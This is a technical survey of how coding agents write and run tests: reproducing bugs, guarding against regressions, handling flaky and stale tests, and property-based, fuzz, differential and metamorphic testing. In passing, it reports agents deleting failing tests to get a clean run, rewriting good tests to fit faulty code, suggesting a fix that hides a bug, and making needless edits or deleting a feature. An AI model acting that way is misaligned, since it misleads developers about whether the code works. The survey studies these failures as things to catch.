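*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) traces five newer repair agents through 500 Python issues, using recorded runs with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For two of the agents, Agentless and SWE-agent, the researchers checked whether the reproduction tests triggered the bug. They did in 41% to 57% of cases, which the study rounds to about 40%. The researchers counted a bug as triggered when the test's output or the agent's log showed it, a looser standard than running the test before and after the developers'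 fix.

All the agents resolved fewer of the issues with two to five fail-to-pass tests than of those with at most one, although the two groups were about equally difficult. Ceka and colleagues conclude that additional tests catch more of the superficial patches. SWE-bench hides these tests from the agents, so the result reflects how strictly it graded the patches and doesn't show whether more tests help an agent while it works. Between 17% and 26% of SWE-agent's patches passed the agent's own tests but failed the benchmark's.

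Ceka and colleagues then looked for ways to raise the rate, using Agentless with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 issues. When the prompt included the files, functions and lines that probably contained the bug, the number of tests that reproduced it rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. Agentless generated at least one successful test for seven issues where it had previously generated none. For another issue, though, the number of successful tests fell from 17 of 30 to 9. A low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, also helped slightly, with a success rate of 46% compared with 42% to 43% at higher temperatures. Generating more tests per issue produced more successful ones but didn't necessarily reproduce more of the issues. Given the gain from including likely bug locations, a developer who already suspects a particular function should name it in the request.

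Current agents do much better. The table compares two results from Kusama and colleagues with one from Mündler and colleagues. The latter tested SWE-agent+, a version of SWE-agent that is also told to run its tests before submitting them.

| Agent and model | Some test fails on old code | Some test goes from fail to pass | Success | Success on Python |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent+, GPT-4 (2024) | 46% | 19% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
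| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 84% | 69% | 56% | 67.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 89% | 79% | 65% | 82.5% |

The 2024 figures come from 276 Python issues and the 2026 figures from 340 issues in eight programming languages, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Claude Opus 5 did worst on Java, at 50%, and C++, at 52.5%. Its tests cost about $1.15 per issue. Its unsuccessful tests still ran 37% of the lines changed by the fix on average, so they often reached the relevant code but didn't check for the right behavior.

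Agents have improved even more at fixing bugs. In Ceka and colleagues' study, agents resolved 66% to 73% of the easiest issues and at most 19% of those that would take a developer one to four hours. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 as resolving 97% of the same 500 issues. For today's agents, writing a valid test that exposes a bug may therefore be harder than writing a patch that passes the benchmark, though the two results come from different samples.

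Writing the test first doesn't help much if the agent has misunderstood the issue. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 issues. On 19 of them, it submitted a patch every time and none worked, and the five patches for an issue tended to resemble one another. When Mehta told it to write and run a minimal failing test before editing, its overall success rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%. A test based on the same misreading fails for a reason that looks right to the agent, so somebody has to compare the test's expected result with the issue.

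### When the bug doesn't appear, or only sometimes

If the reported steps don't produce the symptom, a condition is usually missing, such as a different version, setting or set of data. The agent should list what it tried and what it still needs to know, and then stop. More attempts are unlikely to make up for a vague report. In Ceka and colleagues' experiments, every combination of settings failed on 11 of the 50 issues because the descriptions were too vague. The person who filed the report can often supply the missing detail in one sentence. If not, the developer can add logging to the live program and wait for the bug to happen again. A speculative fix may still be worth making in an emergency, but its description should make clear that nobody has reproduced the bug.

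Some bugs depend on the date or time. Kusama and colleagues describe one in Day.js, a JavaScript date library that should have displayed a certain moment as "4 months ago". That answer is right only for part of 2020, so copying the example from the issue into a test isn't enough. In a successful run, the agent froze the test's clock at 22 August 2020 and loaded the two plugins that together caused the bug. The old code then returned "Infinity years ago". In other runs, the same agent submitted an empty test file or no test.

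Other bugs depend on which of two operations finishes first. The best test forces the harmful order, for example by making one operation wait until the other has reached a certain line. If that isn't possible, the test has to run many times, both before and after the fix. If the bug appears in one run out of 20 and the runs are independent, the unfixed program passes *n* runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. Ten clean runs are weak evidence of a fix, since the unfixed program would pass all ten 60% of the time. It takes 59 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%. Adding a pause to make the test pass is a poor substitute because it may only make the bug rarer.

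### When the report is mistaken

A report can also describe correct behaviour as a bug. Suppose a customer complains that the repaired `split_bill` charged her 34 cents and her friends 33. An agent could write a test requiring equal shares, see it fail, and make it pass by going back to `[33, 33, 33]`. Every step would look correct, but the original bug would be back. The regression test for the sum would catch this unless the agent changed that test too. Before writing any code, the agent should check whether the requirement supports the report, and ask the user if it doesn't.

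Perhaps more often, the report is out of date because someone has already fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 issues whose fixes were already in the code. Depending on the model, the agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. They often didn't try to reproduce the bug, and some edited the code even after noticing that it was gone. The researchers then varied the instructions and added 150 issues with an incorrect or incomplete fix, where the agent should have made a change. The table shows how often the agents left the code alone.

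| Instruction | Already fixed: Sonnet 4.6 | Already fixed: GPT-5.4 mini | Badly fixed: Sonnet 4.6 | Badly fixed: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce, then fix or leave alone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help by itself. They did better when the instruction also said clearly that they could leave the code unchanged, but they then left more of the badly fixed code alone too. To close a report without a change, an agent should therefore have to show that the current code passes a test with the reported input and a few variations of it, in case the earlier fix covered only one example.

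Newer models also make needless changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code needlessly in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents also had an automatic checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. A passing reproduction test might similarly keep an agent with an outdated bug report from making needless changes, but the study didn't test that.

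## Protecting existing behaviour: which tests to run and how to keep them current

Running the rest of the suite, the last step in fixing a bug, protects behaviour that nobody asked the agent to change, and current agents still need that check. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 requests based on the histories of real Python projects. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked the result. Agents broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of their attempts at a series, depending on the model.

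Most of the broken tests checked behaviour that the same agent had added for an earlier request. In one series, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It saw in the project's history that they were brand new, concluded there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. Two tests from an earlier request then failed. The agent couldn't have run those tests because the benchmark hides them. In an ordinary project they would be in the suite if somebody had committed them with the code.

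Broken behaviour also makes later work harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,996 tasks twice with the same agent, once on code written by the project's developers and once on code that included the agent's earlier changes. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed hidden tests from earlier tasks. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such code ended with every test passing. When the agent's code still passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already done, the agent did about as well as on the developers' code.

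A model that completes more tasks may also break existing tests more often. In *TensorBench* (2026), 28.1% of the patches from Codex 5.3 broke an existing test. Codex 5.4 completed more tasks, but 36.7% of its patches broke one. For Codex 5.5, the figure was 23.6%.

### Every test, nearby tests or a selection

Running every test is the safest choice, and in a small project it is quick and cheap. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, the check after each request took a median of 16 to 17 seconds and cost, by their estimate, a tenth of a cent in computing time. In a large project, the full suite can take hours, which is too slow to repeat after every edit.

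Agents therefore often run only the tests near the changed file and miss damage elsewhere. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces Codex updating the tests for jsoup, a Java library that reads web pages, after a 12-line change to how jsoup indents its output. Codex ran the test file for the changed class, found one failure and dealt with it. Two more tests had broken in a different package, and Codex found them only when it ran the whole suite.

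The third choice is to select tests that depend on the changed code. Many research agents let the language model choose them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Agentless records which tests pass before the patch, has the model pick those related to the edited code, and rejects any patch that makes one of them fail. Agentless can miss a regression if the model omits a relevant test, and may reject a correct patch if the model includes an irrelevant one.

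Choosing tests by measuring which code they execute is more dependable than relying on the model's guess. The tool pytest-testmon records which lines each test executes and, after a change, runs only the tests that executed the changed code. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to check patches from an agent meant to make programs faster. This cut the number of tests run by 47% to 99%, depending on the project.

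When the GPT-5.1 agent got feedback from the selected tests instead of only timings, its share of correct patches rose from 91.2% to 96.1% on one benchmark and from 80% to 93% on another. However, on the first benchmark it matched the human expert's speed-up in 24.5% of tasks, down from 33.3%, unless it was also told where the program spent its time. This comparison shows that test feedback helps, but it doesn't measure how many regressions the selected tests missed.

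*Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) reports that pytest-testmon selected 131 of the 151 tests whose results changed after code changes, and missed the other 20. Fewer than half of the tests it selected changed their result, so it also ran many tests unnecessarily. These errors are acceptable while the agent is working, but one missed test in eight is too many for a final check.

Searching the code without running it can be much less accurate. Shang and colleagues tried a simple search for tests that directly use a changed class or function. It found 66% of the tests that the developers later updated, and 98% of its suggestions were wrong. The tests it missed depended on the changed code indirectly, for example through a chain of calls or shared data.

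A sensible routine is to run selected tests after each edit and the full suite before the agent hands over its work. Some selection tools also need a full run for setup. For example, *Names Are All You Need* (2026) describes a tool that follows the names of functions and classes through Python code and must run every test once before it can select any.

Test selection can only choose from existing tests, which may not run the code an agent adds. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of agents' pull requests in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the newly added lines in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. Passing these tests is no evidence that the remaining lines work.

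### TDAD: a map from code to tests

*TDAD* (Test-Driven Agentic Development; Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gives the agent a list of relevant tests in advance. It reads a Python project without running it and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. Links in the graph record which file contains each function, which functions call each other, which files import each other, which class inherits from which, and which tests belong to which code.

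TDAD infers the last kind of link largely from names and folders. It pairs `test_bills.py` with `bills.py`, for instance, and if several files fit, it prefers the nearest one. When a file changes, TDAD looks for affected tests in four ways and gives each test a score:

```text
score = 0.7 × strategy weight + 0.3 × confidence
```

The weight depends on the kind of link, and the confidence on how far TDAD trusts it. The table shows the default values.

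| Link to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct: the test belongs to the changed code | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| File coverage: the test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Call chain: the test reaches the code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Import: the test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

For a direct link, the sum is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.965. If TDAD finds a test in several ways, it keeps the highest score. Scores of 0.8 or more form the top tier, scores from 0.5 to 0.8 the middle tier, and lower scores the bottom tier. By default, TDAD selects at most 50 tests. After a change to `split_bill`, its own tests would score 0.965, and a test of a receipt page that reaches `split_bill` through another function would score 0.658. Alonso and colleagues chose the numbers by judgement and then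 tuned them, so a score ranks tests but isn't the probability that a test will fail. The file-coverage score doesn't come from running the tests, despite its name.

The agent gets a text file that pairs source files with test files, not the graph itself. It also gets 20 lines of instructions telling it to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and repair any failures. Searching a text file needs no special software and uses little of the model's context window. But because TDAD reads the code without running it, it can miss links that arise only while the program runs, such as a call to a function named in a settings file.

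### Did the map reduce regressions?

Alonso and colleagues tested the map on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, with its weights quantised to 4-bit precision so that it would run on an ordinary computer. They compared a default prompt, a prompt with TDD instructions, and TDD instructions together with the map.

| | Default | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and map |
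|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests checked | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests that failed after the patch | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of tests that failed | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that the map cut regressions by 70% compared with the default, and that TDD instructions without the map increased them. They suggest that the long instructions crowded useful code out of the small model's memory and led it to attempt bigger changes.

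The evidence for this is much weaker than the headline suggests. Four tasks account for 683 of the 799 failures in the group with TDD instructions alone. In each, the patch broke every test that had previously passed, including 352 in one Django task. A single mistake that stops a program from loading can cause this, so all 352 failures may come from one error. The share of patches that broke something barely differed between the three groups.

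With the map, the agent submitted no patch for any of those four tasks. An empty patch can't break a test, and the trial's count excluded such tasks. Alonso and colleagues interpret the empty patches as the agent being cautious because the map had shown it what was at risk. However, the agent submitted nothing on 14 tasks by default, 25 with TDD instructions alone, and 26 with the map as well, so most of the increase came with the TDD instructions.

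Alonso and colleagues list the four tasks and one other as examples of severe damage. Without these five, the failure rates are nearly equal, at 1.84% by default, 1.59% with TDD instructions and 1.74% with the map. Dropping the worst cases after seeing the results is not a fair test either, since developers want to avoid patches that break everything. But a result that depends on five tasks out of 100 could easily be different on another 100, and the study includes no significance tests.

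A second trial used 25 tasks, a different small model and another agent program. The agent resolved eight issues with the map and six without it, including four that it resolved only with the map and two only without it. It broke no tests in either case, so this trial couldn't show whether the map prevents regressions. Telling an agent which tests to run is still a good idea and takes little effort, but TDAD's trials don't establish how much it helps. They also provide little evidence about TDD instructions for stronger models, which other researchers have tested separately.

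### Flaky and slow tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the code. Earlier research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026) attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. If a suite contains 20 tests that each fail independently once in 100 runs, 18% of full runs will have at least one false alarm. An agent may respond to a false alarm by editing correct code until the test happens to pass. It may also dismiss a real regression as flakiness.

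Reading a test's code is a poor way to tell whether its failure is flaky or caused by the change. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without special training struggled to identify flaky tests this way, partly because the cause may lie in the code under test. Running the failing test repeatedly on both the old and the new code works better. If it also fails on the old code, the change probably didn't cause the failure. But a few clean runs on the old code don't prove that the change did, because a flaky test can pass several times in a row.

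Agents may write flaky tests more often than people do. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic check flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky more often. Unpredictable values, such as random numbers, appeared in 5.2% of agents' tests and 3.1% of people's, and file access appeared in 4.4% and 3.5%. These are warning signs, and many of the flagged tests will never turn out to be flaky. Using a fixed random seed and a fresh temporary folder for each test removes much of the risk. In *Programming in a Well-Tested System*, Ball quotes a stricter rule from Google, which doesn't allow its small tests to use the disk or the network.

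If nobody can fix a flaky test straight away, the team can move it to a separate group that still runs but doesn't block changes, and assign someone to fix it. Rerunning every failed test until it passes is riskier, because a real but intermittent bug looks just like a flaky test.

Slow tests are a different problem because people and agents stop running them. The team can keep them out of the agent's edit-and-test loop and have a server run them before anyone merges the change. The server should report failures to the agent while the agent can still act on them. If a test runs only once a week, several other changes may already depend on the mistake by the time it fails.

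### Tests that pass but are out of date

A test can also go out of date without failing. Shang and colleagues took 314 changes from ten Java projects and gave agents the new code with the old tests. The agents had to work out which tests to update and where to add new ones. The researchers compared the agents' choices with those of the projects' developers using the F1 score, which is high only if an agent finds most of the right tests and makes few unnecessary edits. The table shows the average score for seven combinations of agent and model.

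| Kind of test | What happened to it | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Breaking | It fails after the change | 60% |
| Missing | Nobody has yet written a test for the new behaviour | 53% |
| Stale | It still passes but no longer properly checks the behaviour | 36% |

The jsoup change caused the three failures and also made another test stale. That test removed all line breaks from the output before comparing it with the expected text. Since the change was about line breaks and indentation, the test passed with both the old and new behaviour. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted text. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all repaired the three failing tests, but none of the agents changed the stale one.

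Something similar could happen to `split_bill`. While the requirement left open who paid the extra cent, it made sense to sort the shares before comparing them:

```python
def test_one_cent_over():
    assert sorted(split_bill(100, 3)) == [33, 33, 34]
```

Suppose the restaurant decides that any extra cents go to the people at the end of the list. The correct result becomes `[33, 33, 34]` in that order, but the test still accepts `[34, 33, 33]`, so it would pass even if the agent never made the change. Removing `sorted` updates the test so that it checks the order.

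Shang and colleagues say the score for stale tests is low because agents run the tests, repair what fails and stop when everything passes, so nothing draws their attention to a test that passes for the wrong reason. The score may be somewhat too harsh, because it counts only the developers' edits as correct, and another developer might have left some of those tests alone. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, are also no longer the newest.

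Running the updated tests on the old code catches many of these cases, since at least one updated test should fail there. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) applied this check to new tests that agents had written for changes in Java projects, and 17% to 20% of the tests passed on both the old and the new code. The check doesn't identify which old test is stale, so the agent has to search the suite for tests of the behaviour that the request mentions, including the ones that pass.

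### When a failing old test should change

Suppose the suite also contains a test that requires exactly `[34, 33, 33]`, and it fails after an agent's edit. If the restaurant has asked for the extra cent to go last, the test is out of date. If the agent was only supposed to make the function faster, and the restaurant relies on the old order, the code is wrong. The failure message is the same in both cases, so the agent has to check the requirement to tell which one applies.

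Google advises its engineers that a test should never need to change after they write it unless the requirements change. In practice, a test may also need to change because it was wrong from the start. The expected result of an old test should change only if it contradicts the current requirement or checks for something the requirement doesn't include. Someone who can say what the requirement is should decide whether either is true, and the agent can then make the edit.

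| Situation | What to change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement still calls for the old result | The code | The agent |
| Someone has deliberately changed the requirement | The expected result | The person responsible for the requirement |
| The test was wrong or over-strict from the start | The expected result | The person responsible for the requirement |
| Only the set-up is out of date, for example after a function gained an argument | The set-up, leaving the expected result alone | The agent, subject to review |
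| The team has removed the feature | Delete the test | The person who approved the removal |
| The requirement doesn't settle the question | Nothing yet | The agent stops and asks |

If the request already states the new behaviour, as with the extra cent, the agent doesn't need to ask for a decision. It should name each old test whose expected result it changed and quote the sentence in the request that justifies the change. Deliberate changes of this kind may be fairly rare. When Pan and colleagues assembled 100 sequences of three real changes each, they had to retire earlier tests in only six. But they selected sequences whose changes fitted together, so the true figure is probably higher.

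Agents can update tests reasonably well. When Wang and colleagues told agents which tests were failing and asked them to update those tests, the best agent succeeded about 74% of the time. The updated tests caught 45% of the small faults that the researchers planted in the code, almost as many as the developers' own versions. But the prompt also told the agents that the new code was right. In everyday work the new code may contain a regression, and an agent that assumes the code is right will rewrite a good test to match it.

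*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports that agents repairing user interface tests without an independent statement of the right behaviour couldn't reliably tell a real repair from a weaker test that happened to pass. In some runs, they got a clean result by deleting the failing test. This can happen without any intent to cheat.

Leaving every old test alone isn't a solution either. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving an agent were more likely to add tests than those without one, and less likely to modify or delete existing tests. That could mean that agents respect old tests or that they overlook stale ones; the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case the suite grows, so somebody has to review it periodically and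 remove tests for behaviour the program no longer needs.

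## After the code is written: tests designed to break it

By this stage, the agent's change passes the planned tests, any bug-exposing test and the rest of the suite. An adversarial test is one that someone, often another agent, writes after the code to try to make the code fail. A failure can mean that the code has a bug, the test is wrong or the requirement has a gap, so someone has to find out which.

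### Blind spots that code and tests share

An agent that overlooks a case while writing a function will probably overlook it again while writing the tests. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that human developers have the same weakness.

Faulty code can also mislead whoever writes tests from it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests that language models generated after faulty code with tests they generated independently. The tests generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of the independent tests.

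Even when the code is correct, generated tests tend to cover ordinary cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests written by four language models. Nearly a fifth didn't run successfully. The rest usually covered boundary cases that the models could infer directly, but often left out unusual values and errors, even for simple functions.

It therefore helps to have a new session write these tests, one that sees the requirement and the function's name and arguments but not its code or existing tests. The tests still won't be fully independent because, as Wu and colleagues note, the same model may interpret the requirement the same way again.

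### Inputs on which right and wrong versions disagree

An adversarial pass starts with a list of risky areas. For `split_bill`, these include leftover cents, tiny bills and unusual group sizes. For each area, the tester writes down a plausible misreading of the requirement and determines what a program based on it would return. The tester then looks for an input for which that program would return the wrong answer, and works out the right answer from the requirement without looking at the code.

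The table shows the shares that a correct version and three plausible wrong ones would return.

| Version | 90 cents, 3 people | 100 cents, 3 people | 100 cents, 6 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 17, 17, 16, 16 |
| Drops the leftover cents | 30, 30, 30 | 33, 33, 33 | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 |
| Gives all surplus cents to the first person | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 33, 33 | 20, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 |
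| Rounds every share up | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 34, 34 | 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 |

All of these versions give the same result in a test with 90 cents. With 100 cents and three people, the surplus-cents version still passes. With 100 cents and six people, all three wrong versions fail. The expected result is easy to work out by hand. Six shares of 16 cents make 96, so four people pay one cent more.

The version that gives the surplus cents to the first share passes every possible test of the sum, because it calculates that share by subtracting the others from the total. It fails a test that no two shares differ by more than one cent, because its shares of 20 and 16 cents differ by four.

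*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure that Meta has automated. When an engineer submits a change, a language model infers its purpose from the code, title and summary, and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, the model borrows a technique from mutation testing and writes a mutant, a copy of the old code with that fault planted in it. It then writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant. The system runs those tests on the engineer's change, and any failure may indicate a bug.

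Meta calls these catching tests. Hardening tests, by contrast, pass when the system generates them and guard against later changes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) explains that if a team keeps only generated tests that pass on the current code, those tests can't catch a bug that the current change has just introduced.

The table compares several of the methods Becker and colleagues tried. A candidate is a test that passes on the old code and fails on the changed code.

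| How the model generated the tests | Tests | Tests that were candidates | Changes with a candidate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For the old code, with no further condition | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| For the old code, using planted faults | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Treating the change itself as a planted fault | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Using a list of the change's risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Becker and colleagues report about four times as many candidates from methods that take the change into account as from hardening methods. That comparison leaves out the simplest method, in the first row, which found candidates for almost as many changes as the method that treats the change as a fault. The list of risks made the clearest difference. However, most candidates were false alarms.

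Writing down the expected behaviour before the tests may help too. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating tests for 90 bugs from Google's production code. One agent wrote tests straight away. The other first wrote a specification that listed what each function requires, what it guarantees and which behaviour is undefined. With five attempts per bug, the specification raised the detection rate from 53.4% to 63.2%. With one attempt, the rate rose from 36.9% to 41.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Adding the specification increased token use by 38%.

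The tests detected the bug in 54.9% of runs where the specification included the rule the bug broke, compared with 19.4% of runs where it didn't. Writing down the rule may not have caused this difference, because a bug that breaks an obvious rule may be easier to detect anyway. In 110 runs, the tests missed the bug even though the specification included the right rule. The test inputs were too simple in 37 of these runs, and the agent skipped a scenario from its own specification in 36.

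A bigger limitation is that both agents worked from code in which the bug was already fixed. In an adversarial pass, the code may still contain the bug, and an agent that derives its specification from that code may record the buggy behavior as a guarantee.

### Property-based testing

A list of misreadings covers only the mistakes that someone thinks of. In property-based testing, the tester instead states a rule that should hold for every valid input and describes what valid inputs look like. A library then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For `split_bill`, the rules are already in the `check_shares` function, so a test with the Python library Hypothesis needs only a few lines:

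```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total_cents=st.integers(0, 100_000),
       people=st.integers(1, 30))
def test_any_bill(total_cents, people):
    check_shares(split_bill(total_cents, people), total_cents, people)
```

If every total and group size in these ranges were equally likely, about three bills in four would leave at least two cents over. The surplus-cents version would therefore fail almost at once. Suppose Hypothesis first finds the failure with 100 cents and six people. It then shrinks the input by trying simpler values and keeping those that still fail, until it can't find anything simpler:

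```text
Falsifying example: test_any_bill(
    total_cents=2,
    people=3,
)
```

Here the first person pays both cents and the other two pay nothing. This is the smallest case that can fail, because this version is wrong only when at least two cents are left over, which requires at least two cents and three people. A developer can see the mistake much faster in this case than in a bill of $86.40 split among seven people.

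The method works best for code with a clear rule that covers many inputs. For example, loading a saved file should return the original data, and a discount should never make a price negative. It's less useful for the look of a web page, where the rule is hard to state.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran a Claude Opus 4.1 agent on 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, looked for rules the code was meant to follow, wrote Hypothesis tests for them, and examined each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

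One report concerned a function in an Amazon library that splits a dictionary (a table of keys and values) into chunks. Joining the chunks should restore the original, but the function kept returning the first chunk. In another, the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that allows only positive ones. The agent suggested replacing the negative samples with zero, which would have hidden the problem. The researchers instead traced it to an unstable calculation, which they corrected.

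Property-based tests written by agents miss bugs mostly because they never try the inputs that trigger them. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and designed them so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. Agents had to find the bugs by writing property-based tests from the documentation. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of them. In a sample of failed attempts by several models, 31% failed because the test filtered out the inputs that triggered the bug, and another 31% failed because the generator's range didn't include those inputs.

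Both mistakes are easy to make with `split_bill`. If the generator produces only groups of one or two, at most one cent is left over, and the surplus-cents version always passes. It also always passes if the agent adds `assume(total_cents % people == 0)`, which discards every bill that doesn't divide evenly. Maaz and colleagues advised their agent to narrow the inputs after a false alarm. That is sensible, but the agent should have to show that the requirement justifies each exclusion, or it may exclude the inputs that expose the bug.

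Property-based tests don't replace ordinary ones. When Jing and colleagues asked models for a failing test without mentioning property-based testing, the models wrote ordinary tests with fixed inputs. Sonnet 4.6's property-based tests reliably found 86.8% of the bugs, and adding its ordinary tests raised this to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, a weaker model, found 42.1% of the bugs when told to use property-based testing and 50.1% when it wasn't.

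### Structured fuzzing

Stenström found crashes in his web page parser by fuzzing it with broken input. Random text is rarely useful for testing a program that reads a particular format, because the program rejects it immediately and most of the code never runs. A structured fuzzer follows the rules of the format and varies the contents, for example by generating a valid order with an enormous quantity. It works well for file importers, compilers and anything else that accepts complicated input from outside.

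Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, used random programs to test Axon, a compiler that an agent wrote under human supervision. Computer-checked proofs cover much of Axon, but not the parts that read and print text. A fuzzer generated random programs, printed them as text, read them back and checked that they were unchanged. It used random values for a third of the constants and chose the rest from a list of extreme values, where mistakes are more likely.

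The first 13.77 million programs all failed at their first line because the printer declared variables in a form that the parser didn't accept. After the repair agent fixed this, three more mismatches appeared. Once those were repaired too, another 18 million programs passed.

The first 13.77 million runs had therefore revealed just one fault. People often mistake the number of runs for a measure of thoroughness when most inputs fail or stop at the same place. Looking only for crashes is also a mistake. The surplus-cents version of `split_bill` never crashes on a valid bill but still charges the wrong amounts.

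### Differential testing

Comparing a new program's output with a reference program's, as Kling did when translating LibJS, is called differential testing. It works best when a trustworthy older version exists, or when someone can write a slow program that is obviously correct. For the bill splitter, such a program could hand out the cents one at a time:

```python
def deal_out_cents(total_cents, people):
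    shares = [0] * people
    for cent in range(total_cents):
        shares[cent % people] += 1
    return shares
```

For 100 cents and six people, this returns four shares of 17 cents and two of 16, which differs from the surplus-cents version's result. The test should sort both lists before comparing them, because the requirement doesn't specify an order.

Rinard also used this method on Axon. Axon's proofs rely on a formal model of how the processor behaves, so a mistake in the model can make a proved program go wrong on a real machine. The test ran random sequences of instructions in the model and on the machine. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. In one case, the model compared decimal numbers as if they were whole numbers, which reversed the order of negative ones. An agent made five repairs, and the repair phase cost $19.19 in total. The next 4,600 sequences exposed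 no defects.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied the idea to 877 patches from three agents. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model an agent's patch and the developers' patch, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. To remove flaky tests, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with both patches.

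PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers then examined 77 of these patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---:|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, SymPy wrongly treated ordinary coordinates as imaginary numbers and failed to create a point. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates under that setting, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that were imaginary. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, and only the developers' version rejected it.

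Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is probably out of date. The large number of undecided cases may persist, because it came from issues that didn't specify the behaviour in question.

These results also show the main misuse of differential testing, which is to treat every difference as a bug. Two of the four correct patches looked suspicious only because the tests used inputs with no defined correct behaviour. Teams seldom have the developers' correct patch to compare with, but they can compare the change with the old version wherever behaviour should stay the same, or with a second solution from a different model.

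### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is useful when the right answer is hard to calculate and there is no second program to compare against. It checks whether the answers to related inputs relate to each other as they should. One example in the instructions from Maaz and colleagues is that sin(π − x) should equal sin(x), which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of either. The method also suits simulations and search engines. For example, adding a filter to a search shouldn't produce extra results.

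For `split_bill`, adding a cent to the bill should never lower the largest share. The surplus-cents version breaks this rule. When three people split two cents, the largest share is two cents, but when they split three cents, everyone pays one.

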